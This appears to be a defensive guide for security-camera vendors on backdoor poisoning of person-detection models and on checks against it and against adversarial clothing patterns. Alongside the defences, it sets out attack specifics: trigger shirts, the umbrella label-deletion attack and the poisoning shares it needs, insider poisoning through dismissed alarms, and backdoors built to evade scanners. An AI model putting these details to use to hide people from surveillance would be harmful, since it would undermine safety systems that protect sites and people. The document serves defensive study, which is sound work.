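Ma and colleagues tested a backdoor on people in front of real cameras. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in shirts of other colours with the same bear, then drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. The detector learned from the other shirts to react only to the combination of colour and bear.

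The researchers then ran the poisoned detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames.

| Detector | Wearer hidden indoors | Wearer hidden outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 94.7% | 99.4% |

These rates are far above those of the early adversarial T-shirts, and the blue shirt doesn't look suspicious. The detector has learned to respond to a design the attacker chose, so he doesn't have to search for one that fools it. Distance and lighting affected the results most, since they determine how clearly the bear appears on camera. Zhao and colleagues put the attack's range at about 10 metres.

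The researchers could plant the backdoor in Faster R-CNN only by interfering with the training as well as altering the labels. The backdoor then hid the wearer in up to 94% of frames on average. This agrees with the 2026 results for the same detector.

Other work on clothing helps to show how many pictures an attacker needs to poison. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a printed face as the trigger and varied the share of poisoned pictures. The attack's success rate was 58% at a share of 1%, 85% at 5% and 90% at 50%, so most of the gain came from the first few per cent. *TransCAB* (2022) used a T-shirt as the trigger and correctly labelled pictures. A vendor that wants to test whether its checks find a backdoor could plant one in a copy of its own detector, and the paper's public dataset of about 11,350 frames could save it some filming.

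### An umbrella and a mug

Zhao and colleagues' attack needs no special object and no new pictures. Its trigger is a spatial relationship, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker searches the existing labels for pairs of boxes that meet three conditions:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.
- The person's left edge lies within the width of the umbrella.
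- The person's right edge does too.

In COCO's training set, 1,779 of 118,287 pictures (1.5%) contained such a pair. The researchers deleted the person's box in each pair and trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with almost entirely standard settings. The mAP on ordinary pictures changed by less than a point.

They then filmed people with umbrellas at distances of up to 17 metres, in weak and strong light and from all sides. YOLOv3 missed the person under the umbrella in 99.7% of frames, and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. When the umbrella moved naturally, the rates were still 95% and 96%. When it was in a position that shouldn't have activated the backdoor, the detectors missed the person in only 0.5% and 1.6% of frames. The published tables don't show how often a clean detector missed the same people under the umbrella, but ordinary misses are unlikely to explain rates this high.

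This is the most worrying result for a vendor that outsources its labelling, because the attacker needs so little access. But he can't add pictures, so he has to choose a trigger that is already common in the data. The researchers found that the attack became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the pictures contained the trigger. Anything that common will probably also appear at customers' sites. A vendor that includes people with umbrellas in its rain tests would find this particular backdoor even if it wasn't looking for one.

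The mug in DETOUR, from April 2026, is the opposite kind of trigger. The malicious provider photographs it from many angles and pastes it into the training pictures at different places and sizes, so that the backdoor works wherever the mug appears. For a disappearance attack, the provider poisons 70% of the pictures, and can do so only because nobody else sees the data.

Liu and colleagues tested the trigger at positions 50 pixels apart across 640-by-640-pixel pictures. On the transformer-based detector DETR, their two disappearance attacks succeeded 91% and 99% of the time on average. An older method that trained with the trigger in one corner worked almost perfectly in that corner, but only 16% and 10% of the time across the picture.

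These tests were digital, and the size of the mug makes them hard to apply to a fence camera. The main test used a trigger 50 pixels high. At the distance where a 10-centimetre mug appears that large, a person 1.75 metres tall would measure 875 pixels, more than the height of the picture. At the distance where a person measures 86 pixels, the minimum Axis recommends, the mug would be about five pixels high. In a separate experiment, shrinking a simpler trigger from 50 to 10 pixels cut the success rate from 87% to less than 10%. An intruder would have to hold the mug near the lens, or the provider would have to choose a larger trigger, such as a board or a van.

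### From the laboratory to a vendor's mixed data

In most of these experiments, the attacker can poison any part of a single dataset, but a vendor's data comes from several sources, and each outsider controls only some of it. Suppose a contractor labels 10% of the training pictures. An annotator there would have to alter 9% of the contractor's pictures to poison 0.9% of the total. Reaching the 20% that Chan and colleagues used for their disappearance attack would take twice as many pictures as the contractor handles.

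NIST's warning that a few dozen images can be enough looks pessimistic for the detectors tested here, since 0.9% of COCO is more than 1,000 images. But the 0.9% threshold comes from one trigger, one detector and an attack that changed the person's class, so it isn't a safe limit for other products.

An attacker who supplies pretrained weights can poison as much of the original training data as he likes. The vendor then trains the detector further on its own clean data, which weakens some backdoors more than others. After Chan and colleagues trained their poisoned detectors further on a clean dataset, the attacks that change an object's class worked less than 20% of the time, but the disappearance attack still hid 63% of people from Faster R-CNN and 51% from YOLOv3. In Ma and colleagues' similar test with the detector CenterNet, the blue shirt still worked in 78% of frames on average.

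A vendor with limited time should therefore first check where its pretrained weights came from and who runs its training, then check its labelling contractors. A public dataset that makes up a small part of the training data is less of a concern, unless it supplies most of the images of an important scene.

The vendor's training may also differ from the laboratory's in ways that affect the backdoor. Chan and colleagues varied their training pictures only by flipping some of them, whereas vendors often crop, resize and recolour theirs as well. Those changes could destroy a small trigger, or they could make the backdoor work under more conditions, as the triggers of random size did. All these studies counted objects or frames, and none measured whether an alarm reached a guard.

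Researchers planted every backdoor described here in their own models. None of these studies documents the poisoning of a security camera product in use, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. The lack of a case in these studies is only weak reassurance, because a working backdoor would be as hard to recognise afterwards as a working adversarial pattern.

### Hypothetical example: dismissed alarms as training data

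Training data can also become unreliable without an attacker. Suppose a vendor collects pictures from the alarms that guards dismiss and adds them to its next training set as negatives (pictures with nobody in them). This is a sensible way to teach a detector to ignore bushes and spiders, as long as the pictures really have nobody in them.

At one customer's warehouse, night staff in reflective vests cross the yard and set off the alarm about 20 times a night. The guards know them and dismiss every alarm, so after 90 nights the vendor's training set has 1,800 pictures of people labelled as empty scenes. The other 498,200 pictures include 4,200 of people in reflective vests at night, all labelled correctly.

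- Share of all pictures: 1,800 ÷ 500,000 = 0.36%
- Share of the relevant scene type: 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,200) = 30%

The first figure looks negligible, and a random check of 200 pictures would have about an even chance of finding none of the bad ones (0.9964²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49). But the second figure is the one that affects the detector. With a common type of loss, each picture labelled "person" adds −log(p) and each picture labelled empty adds −log(1 − p), where p is the detector's score. If the detector can't tell the correctly labelled vest pictures from the mislabelled ones, a score of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.76, while 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pulls the score for people in vests towards 0.70, the share with correct labels.

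With Frigate's example settings, 0.70 is above the first threshold of 0.6 but below the required median of 0.85, so the recorder would drop these people. Saving several frames from each alarm makes matters worse:

| | One picture per alarm | Five pictures per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled pictures | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Share of all pictures | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| Share of people in vests at night | 30% | 68% |
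| Score that training favours | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Real detectors use more complicated losses, so these scores are only a guide. The detector might also learn to recognise the warehouse yard itself, which would limit most of the damage to that site. Otherwise the update would spread the weakness to every customer, and a burglar anywhere could benefit from it by wearing a reflective vest.

Someone who knew that a detector was trained on dismissed alarms could exploit this deliberately. A guard could dismiss alarms for an accomplice, or a man could walk past the fence in the same jacket every night until the guards began dismissing the alarms he triggered. The weakness arises because the dismiss button records "nobody there" and "somebody we know" in the same way. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor trains on dismissed alarms and, if it does, how it tells the two apart.

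## Checking training data and models for poisoning before release

A deleted box is easy to spot in the training data, because the picture shows a person and the label file doesn't. Once training has turned the deletion into weights, nobody can find it by looking. A vendor should therefore check the data first and the finished model afterwards, in roughly this order:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
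|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance records, hashes and signatures | Files that someone changed after the vendor received them | Data that was already poisoned on arrival |
| 2. A limit on each source's share | Nothing, but it limits the damage one source can do | Triggers that need few pictures |
| 3. Double labelling | Deleted boxes and wrong classes | Attacks with correct labels |
| 4. Searches for unlabelled people and duplicates | Missing boxes, and one pattern copied into many pictures | Faint triggers |
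| 5. Source and format of the model file | Replaced files and hidden program code | A backdoor that the publisher itself planted |
| 6. A repeated training run | A tampered training program, if its output differs | Poisoned data, which the repeat also uses |
| 7. Comparison with the previous version | New weaknesses in scenes that the recordings contain | Triggers that the recordings don't contain |
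| 8. A backdoor scan | Some triggers that nobody knew about | Triggers unlike those the scanner looks for |

### Records, hashes and signatures

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), lists operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. The guidance covers all kinds of AI, so a camera vendor has to work out how the controls apply to images and bounding boxes.

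One of these controls is a signed, append-only record of changes, which lets people add entries but not rewrite old ones. For a detector, the entries should show which site or dataset a picture came from, who drew its bounding boxes, who changed them later and which training runs used it. If a reviewer finds a bad label, the vendor can look up everything else the same annotator drew or changed.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a pixel or moves a bounding box. The agencies recommend hashing data in storage and in transit, and having whoever revises the data digitally sign the revision. Cropped or flipped copies that the vendor keeps for training also count as revisions. Before each training run, the vendor should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

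Hashes also guard against a cheap way to poison public datasets. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses for pictures. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The NSA estimates that gaining enough control over such a dataset to poison it costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the publisher lists a hash for each picture, the vendor can discard every download that doesn't match.

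None of this shows that the labels are correct. If a contractor deletes boxes before delivery, the vendor's hash can only show that the data hasn't changed since it was hashed. The agencies also suggest requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign this without having checked, so the vendor should ask which checks the supplier carried out and what they found.

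### Wrong labels, missing people and duplicates

The guidance sets no limit on how much of a training set may come from one source, but a vendor should set one for each type of scene. Wrong labels can be rare overall and still common in one type, as with the reflective vests. By the simplified calculation in that example, if no source supplies more than 5% of any scene type, a single source that mislabels everything can lower the score to no less than 0.95.

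Such a limit is weaker protection against a backdoor. If the trigger is a rare jacket that appears only in the attacker's pictures, he chose the label on every picture of it, even if his pictures are a small share of the total.

In double labelling, two people from different firms draw boxes on the same picture without seeing each other's work. A program matches their boxes by how much they overlap (IoU) and sends any mismatch to a third person. A vendor that can't afford to label everything twice can do it for a random sample. If 0.9% of pictures have altered labels, roughly what Zhao and colleagues' umbrella attack needed, a sample of 332 pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

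A single mismatch proves little, because honest annotators miss people too. The reviewer should sort the mismatches by annotator, site, clothing and nearby objects. Twelve missed people spread over twelve annotators suggest ordinary carelessness, but the vendor should investigate if one annotator missed all twelve and every missed person was holding an umbrella.

The vendor can search the whole dataset for unlabelled people by running a second detector over it and listing every person found without a matching box. In the vest example, 1,800 of the 500,000 pictures show unlabelled people. If the second detector finds 90% of these and wrongly detects a person in 0.5% of the other pictures, it lists 1,620 pictures with missing labels and 2,491 false alarms. A reviewer then has to look at about 4,100 pictures instead of half a million. The second detector should come from a different source and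 be trained on different data, or it may miss the same people.

Duplicates need another method, because a cryptographic hash matches only identical files. For near-duplicates, NSA recommends techniques such as fuzzy matching and clustering. Two kinds of match deserve a closer look:

- nearly identical pictures in which only one copy has a box around the person
- the same small pattern in many unrelated scenes

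Some attacks, such as the one in *Attacking by Aligning*, leave all the labels correct, so the repeated pattern may be the only visible trace. To find it, the program has to compare small regions as well as whole pictures. The agencies recommend cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run, which matters most for vendors that keep adding customers' footage.

### The model file and the training run

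A vendor that starts from downloaded weights should get them from the original publisher, compare the file's hash with the published one and ask what data the publisher trained them on. Some common file formats, including those built on Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Formats such as safetensors store the weights without any code, which protects the vendor's computers. They don't remove a backdoor from the model, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights and can be stored in any format.

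*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mentions a proposal to recalculate the model file's hash regularly. On a customer's camera, this check would reveal a replaced file unless the intruder also replaced the stored hash. The check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the vendor first calculated the hash.

The vendor records the data version, training program, settings and random seeds so that a second team can repeat the run on other machines. The team should use its own trusted copy of the program. BadDet+, for instance, depends on an extra penalty in the training program, which a clean copy wouldn't contain. Small calculation differences between machines can change the weights, so a difference in weights doesn't prove tampering. The two detectors may also behave alike on every ordinary picture even if one has a backdoor. If the vendor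 doubts the first run, it can ship the second team's model.

Comparing successive versions of a detector can reveal a weakness that an update introduced. Suppose a fixed set of recordings shows 10,000 people. The new version finds 70 people whom the old one missed, but misses 60 whom the old one found, so recall rises by 0.1 percentage points. If 45 of those 60 people wear reflective vests, the update has made the detector worse at an important kind of scene. A reviewer therefore has to examine the lost detections as well as the change in recall.

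### Why good accuracy can't rule out a backdoor

A backdoored detector can draw the same boxes as a clean one on every image without the trigger, so no passing score on a clean test set can tell them apart. A larger test set helps only if it contains the trigger, and even then the average can hide the effect. If 3 out of 10,000 people wear the trigger and the detector misses all three because of it, recall falls by 0.03 percentage points.

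Monitoring after release also misses a backdoor until someone uses it, because an unused backdoor doesn't change the system's performance. The NSA suggests that a sudden change in performance points to an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to come from changing conditions.

### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, starts from the harm a backdoor might do and searches for a pattern that causes it. To look for a backdoor that turns people into dogs, the scanner calculates a small patch that has this effect on many pictures:

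minimise over m and p: average loss((1 − m) × picture + m × p, "dog") + λ × size of m

Here p is the patch's colours, m is a mask setting where the patch covers the picture, and λ sets how strongly the search penalises large patches. The calculation resembles the one for an adversarial pattern, but if training has taught the model to associate a trigger with "dog", the scanner should find a small, effective patch more easily than in a clean model. The scanner repeats the search for other pairs of classes and flags the model if one of the patches works suspiciously well.

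The search takes much longer for a detector than for a classifier, which gives one answer for the whole picture. As Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, explain, the scanner also has to consider which boxes the attacker may have targeted. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per detector on average, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US research programme TrojAI. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds because it narrows the search:

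1. It runs the model on a few clean pictures and selects the pairs of classes that seem most open to attack.
2. It places a trial patch near objects of one class and adjusts it briefly to push all candidate boxes towards the other class.
3. It keeps the boxes that respond most strongly and continues with those.
4. It restricts the patch to a polygon, since a real trigger is more likely to be a solid object than scattered pixels.
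5. It measures how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is in the changed boxes.

The last step must distinguish backdoors from ordinary weaknesses, because a computed patch can also fool an unpoisoned detector more than half the time.

In its developers' tests, ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 detectors of four designs, 290 with a backdoor and 304 without. Scanners adapted from classifiers were correct for 61%. The 94% figure combines missed backdoors with false flags, about 36 errors in all. The false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 12%, if every error was a false flag, and the detection rate as low as 88%, if every error was a miss.

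### The TrojAI detector rounds

The models came from two rounds of TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, gave competitors some to practise on, and tested their scanners on others it kept secret. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the practice models for Round 10, and NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes Round 13.

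| | Round 10 (2022) | Round 13 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice models | 144, half of them backdoored | 128 |
| Detectors | Two designs | SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR |
| Pictures | COCO | Artificial traffic signs on road scenes, and aerial pictures |
| Effect of the trigger | Wrong class | Wrong class, or a deleted, moved or added box |
| AUC of the best reported reconstruction method | 0.96 | 0.93 |

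AUC is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't show how many clean models a scanner flags at a particular cut-off, which a vendor needs to know. The ODSCAN paper describes Round 13 as the harder test, because Round 10 used only two model designs and one dataset. In Round 13, some triggers worked only in the right colour, shape, texture or position, and a scanner had ten minutes per model.

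Neither round closely matches a security camera's task. Round 13 contained no YOLO detector, and its images showed traffic signs and aerial views rather than people at a fence. Cheng and colleagues' public ODSCAN code scans for backdoors that change an object's class or make a false object appear. A vendor that also wants to check for backdoors that hide intruders from the detector would have to extend the code or use another scanner.

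Reconstruction also relies on the trigger being small and consistent. Reese and colleagues warn that it can work poorly when several triggers have the same effect or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. A person under an umbrella is a hard trigger to reconstruct because it is a relationship between two objects, and there may be no patch to find. Attackers can also prepare for a scan. TrojAI researchers developed GRASP, which strengthens a backdoor so that this kind of search doesn't find it.

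Other scanners look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights and need no images. They are fast and work best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Teams competing in TrojAI generally did better with trigger reconstruction.

### Checking for unusual stability with TRACE

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method that tests images rather than the model's weights. It uses only the detector's output, so a buyer could try it on a closed product that reports bounding boxes and confidence scores.

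To find false objects, TRACE blends the picture with about 30 other backgrounds, each faint enough to leave the objects visible. A real object's score tends to vary because the detector also relies on the surroundings, but a trigger works almost equally well on any background, so a false object's score stays steady. For example, if a real person scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 on three backgrounds and a false person scores 0.91, 0.90 and 0.92, the variances are 0.016 and 0.00007, so the false person looks suspicious. Stop signs and other uniform objects also get steady scores, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and stops treating those that look genuine as suspicious.

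When a trigger hides a person from the detector, that person has no score to compare, so TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many places in the picture. The detector normally recognises the sign everywhere, but the sign's score drops near a trigger that hides objects. If the sign covers the trigger, the detector may find the missing person again. TRACE combines the results of both tests into one number and flags the picture if that number exceeds a threshold.

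The researchers tested TRACE on 42 backdoored models. The table shows its AUC on COCO, which measures how well it separates pictures with a trigger from those without.

| Detector | Average of seven attacks | Objects disappear | Two ordinary objects as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| DETR | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

These results are much better than those of the five rival methods in the same test, but Zhang and colleagues report AUC and F1 instead of separate detection and false-positive rates. A live camera would need a tiny false-positive rate. At ten frames a second, even 0.1% would produce 864 false flags per camera per day. TRACE also needs about 80 extra runs of the detector for each picture. Checking only pictures that raised an alarm would save computing time but would miss backdoors that hide intruders, because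 those raise no alarm.

When the researchers trained a backdoor to evade TRACE, one version still hid 75% of objects while TRACE's AUC fell to 0.58, barely better than chance. Their claim that TRACE resists attackers who know about it is therefore less convincing for disappearance attacks.

TRACE can flag a picture only if it contains the trigger. Before release, it may be worth running TRACE on training pictures from outside sources, because an attacker could have added the trigger to some of them. If a supplier planted the backdoor in pretrained weights and kept the poisoned pictures, the vendor may have no pictures with the trigger to test.

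### Why clean data often fails to repair a model

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the suspect model further on clean pictures. Dunnett and colleagues tried this against BadDet+ on detectors for traffic signs. They used 50 or 100 clean pictures, about 2% or 4% of the training data, and repeated each test ten times with different pictures. They also tried a variant called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

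Before the repair, BadDet+ hid 93% to 98% of signs with triggers at fixed positions, depending on the detector. It still hid more than 40% in most cases after the repair, even when the repair used 100 clean pictures. For attacks that change an object's class, the older BadDet generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+. A vendor may have far more than 100 clean pictures, so these results don't show that every repair would fail. But Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack survived training on a whole clean dataset.

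Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the detector to change its response to the trigger. Fine-tuning may weaken that response as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Repairs can look much more successful on image classifiers. FeatureRE, a method from the TrojAI programme, reduced attack success to 0.26%. Methods like this don't transfer easily to detectors, which produce many boxes per picture and can miss or add objects as well as misclassify them. Dunnett and colleagues add that pruning methods, which remove suspicious parts of a network, are designed for convolutional classifiers and would need careful rework for transformers. They also note that methods that train on attacked pictures must first have a way to generate suitable attacks on a detector.

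Reese and colleagues found only one repair method designed for detectors, which comes from *Towards Robust Object Detection*. It checks for inconsistencies between a detector's modules and works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, even when the defender knows the model has one. Replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it.

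### Hypothetical example: what a flag means

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A vendor uses it on supplied models, of which one in 100 has a backdoor. Out of 10,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 495 of them.

The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is 90 ÷ (90 + 495), or about 15%. Most flags are false because there are so many more clean models to flag by mistake. The share depends heavily on how common backdoors are:

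| Models with a backdoor | Flagged models that have one | Unflagged models that have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

If half the models had a backdoor, as in the competition's Round 10 practice set, a flag from this scanner would almost always be right. Nobody knows the share among commercial detectors, but it is probably far below half. The low figures in the last column also depend on the 90% detection rate, which could be much lower if a supplier tested their backdoor against public scanners before delivery.

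If the vendor runs a second scanner with the same error rates on the 585 flagged models, it flags 81 of the backdoored ones and about 25 of the clean ones. A model that both scanners flag then has a 77% chance of having a backdoor. This assumes the scanners make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both react to the same natural weakness.

### What to do with a flag

A 15% chance of a backdoor is too high to ignore and too low to accuse a supplier. The vendor should hold the release and investigate:

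1. **Preserve the evidence.** Keep the exact model file, its hash, the scanner's version and settings, and any reconstructed trigger.
2. **Test the trigger on new pictures.** Paste it onto people who weren't in the scan, next to a random patch of the same size and colours. If the two patches have the same effect, the scanner may have found nothing unusual.
3. **Try it on another detector.** Use one of the same design with separate data and weights. If the trigger fools both, an ordinary weakness is more likely. If it fools only the suspect model, a backdoor becomes more likely, though not certain.
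4. **Search the training data.** Look for the trigger or something similar, and use the provenance record to find out who supplied those pictures and labels.
5. **Check the scanner.** Run it on clean models of the same design and on copies with a planted backdoor. If it flags many of the clean ones, the original flag means little.

TrojAI researchers found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, even when nobody has tampered with it. An attacker may be able to exploit these weaknesses as they would a planted backdoor. If the reconstructed trigger works when printed, the vendor should treat it as an adversarial pattern and test it with real people walking past the camera.

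If the evidence points to a backdoor, or the vendor can't explain the flag, it should discard the model and train a new one from different weights and checked data. Fine-tuning the suspect model and scanning it again is a poor substitute, because the second scan may miss any part of a backdoor that fine-tuning didn't remove. The vendor also has to check its other products for the same weights or data, and tell the supplier, whose other customers may have the same model.

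## Choosing defences against adversarial patterns and testing them

A new model trained to replace a poisoned one will still be vulnerable to adversarial patterns, because that weakness comes from ordinary training. To defend against these patterns, a vendor can harden the detector, clean up images before they reach it, or add a check that doesn't rely on it. Most published defences work well against the patterns their developers had in mind, so the vendor also has to test its choice against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

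### Training the detector on patterns

Adversarial training adds no computing time once the camera is running, so it suits small devices. The vendor does the extra computing during development, and the detector usually loses a little accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the February 2026 benchmark, adversarial training protected YOLOv3 well, but only against known attacks.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) examines what happens when the attacker responds to a hardened detector. The researchers computed a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on it, computed a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle. Detectors from later rounds performed better than earlier ones, but later patches did more damage than the first. A hardened detector facing a patch newer than its training regained only part of the performance it had with a plain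 grey patch or no patch.

A vendor that uses adversarial training should therefore finish by generating new adversarial patterns against the detector's final weights. Testing with the old patterns after the last round of training only measures how well the detector handles patterns it was trained on.

### Finding the pattern and covering it

A second group of defences searches each picture for a suspicious area, paints over it and passes the result to the detector. The largest comparison of these is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV. The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 test pictures. The attacker had the detector's weights but did not account for the defence in the main test. The table gives the average precision for detecting people,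 in per cent.

| Defence | What it looks for | No patch | With patches, average | With patches, worst case | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on ordinary pictures can't rebuild | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a separate detector | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
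| LGS | Abrupt changes in brightness | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Patch outlines, using a segmentation network | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually varied pixels | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
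| DIFFender | Areas that an image generator would redraw | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

The top three defences are within a point of each other on average, so their order means little. They differ more in speed and worst-case performance. PAD takes about half a minute per picture, long enough for an intruder to cross the whole view. A system that analyses ten frames a second has 0.1 seconds for each one, and only NutNet, Adyolo and SAC were that fast on the researchers' hardware. The chip in a small camera would probably be slower.

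Although NutNet was the best defence on average, it lowered YOLOv7's average precision from 95.6% to 87.2% without patches and from 65.1% to 63.7% with them. A vendor therefore can't assume that a defence that suited most detectors will suit its own.

These defences do worse against patterns on clothing than their averages suggest. Average precision against a pattern from earlier "invisibility cloak" research was 64% with NutNet, 59% with PAD, 52% with NAPGuard and 4% with SAC. The researchers then retrained three of the defences on part of their own collection, which did not include the cloak or a similar T-shirt pattern.

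| Defence | Cloak, before | Cloak, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% | 71% | 34% | 64% |
| Adyolo | 18% | 22% | 8% | 38% |
| NAPGuard | 52% | 73% | 50% | 71% |

Much of the weakness therefore came from training on too narrow a range of patches, which a vendor can fix. *The Unseen Adversaries* likewise states that patch defences are vulnerable to unfamiliar patches and noise, and that a shortage of patch collections has held back their development. But more data doesn't always help, since Adyolo improved only slightly against the cloak.

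Covering a patch can also prevent false alarms. A supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes tests of a patch that makes detectors report a person who isn't there. NutNet and PAD removed these false detections on all six detectors tested. Adyolo made the problem slightly worse on five of them, because its network can mistake the patch for a person.

To check whether the digital results held for physical patches, the researchers printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Defences that did well on digital patches generally did well on printed ones. PAD was the exception, because it often mistook people for patches and covered them. All the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, and they did better in stronger light. A test in bright daylight with people walking past at an angle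 would therefore overstate how well a defence works.

### Newer methods from 2026

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined covering with adversarial training. They point out that earlier defences had faced only patches, whereas some garments carry a pattern all over. Their method looks for strong contrast at several scales. For two neighbouring pixels with brightness a and b, it calculates:

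detail = (b − a) ÷ √2

Two pixels of 0.5 give 0, while 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.49. The method then combines neighbouring pixels into larger blocks and compares those, so it can detect both fine speckle and broad blotches. It blurs the picture wherever the detail exceeds a threshold at any scale. An adversarially trained detector then examines the result, in case the attacker has kept the contrast low enough to avoid the blurring.

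The researchers report that this combination beat the average precision of earlier defences by 21.73%, even when they computed patterns specifically to defeat it. That makes it one of the more promising options against whole garments. However, their claim that adversarial patterns have unusually high contrast is based on five samples from each of two attacks and 16 pieces of ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that loud but harmless T-shirts can have similar contrast. A vendor therefore needs to check how often the method blurs people in ordinary clothes and whether the detector still finds them.

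For small cameras, *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a lighter filter that runs on the device's CPU while the detector runs on the GPU. The paper tests it with YOLOv4 on two image datasets of people. A vendor with a newer detector would have to measure both the protection and the delay again.

### Raising an alarm about the pattern

The system can show a suspicious area to the guard instead of covering it. A burglar in a patterned jacket may then set off an alarm even if the detector never finds a person. The best tool for showing these areas is not necessarily the best one for covering them. In the ICCV comparison, NAPGuard outlined the patches most accurately, while NutNet did more to restore the detection of people.

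NAPGuard's main weakness is natural-looking patterns. The overlap (IoU) between the area it marked and the real patch was 77% for one conspicuous type of patch, but only 11% for a patch that looked like a dog. The dog patch was also a much weaker attack. Undefended detectors still reached an average precision of 73% against it, compared with 37% against the conspicuous patch.

False flags could make this approach unusable. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) tested DetectorGuard, a system that issues an alert when it suspects a patch, with the detector YOLOR. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 2.4% of ordinary pictures from COCO and 5.2% of those from VOC, another public collection. At ten frames a second, the lower rate would mean about 20,700 flagged frames per camera per day. The vendor could require the flag to persist over several frames and to move with an object,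 but a floral dress would meet both conditions. A flag is more useful at a fence at night, where nobody should be walking, than at a station entrance.

### ObjectSeeker, from masked copies to a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects, whatever the attacker knows. Xiang and colleagues' ObjectSeeker provides such a proof for one patch and works with any ordinary detector:

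1. Draw 30 evenly spaced horizontal lines and 30 vertical lines across the picture.
2. For each line, make two copies of the picture, each with everything on one side of the line blacked out. This gives 120 copies.
3. Run the detector on the original and on every copy.
4. Discard a box from a copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original, because it is probably a duplicate.
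5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and add them to the boxes from the original.

Suppose an attacker wears a patch on his chest. At least one line should pass below the patch and above his feet. The copy that keeps only the part of the image below this line doesn't contain the patch, so if the detector recognises his legs as a person in that copy, he can't prevent it from drawing that box.

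He could still try to get the box discarded in step 4, by making the detector draw another box in the original. But that box would have to cover more than 60% of the first, so it would usually cover part of him too. ObjectSeeker can guarantee a detection if:

(0.6 × area of the box − part of the box outside the person) ÷ area of the person > 0

Suppose the person's true box measures 40 by 100 pixels, an area of 4,000, and the box around the legs has an area of 1,900, of which 100 lie outside the true box. The result is (1,140 − 100) ÷ 4,000 = 0.26, so the final output must contain a box that covers more than a quarter of the person. Merging in step 5 can't undo this because it only makes boxes larger.

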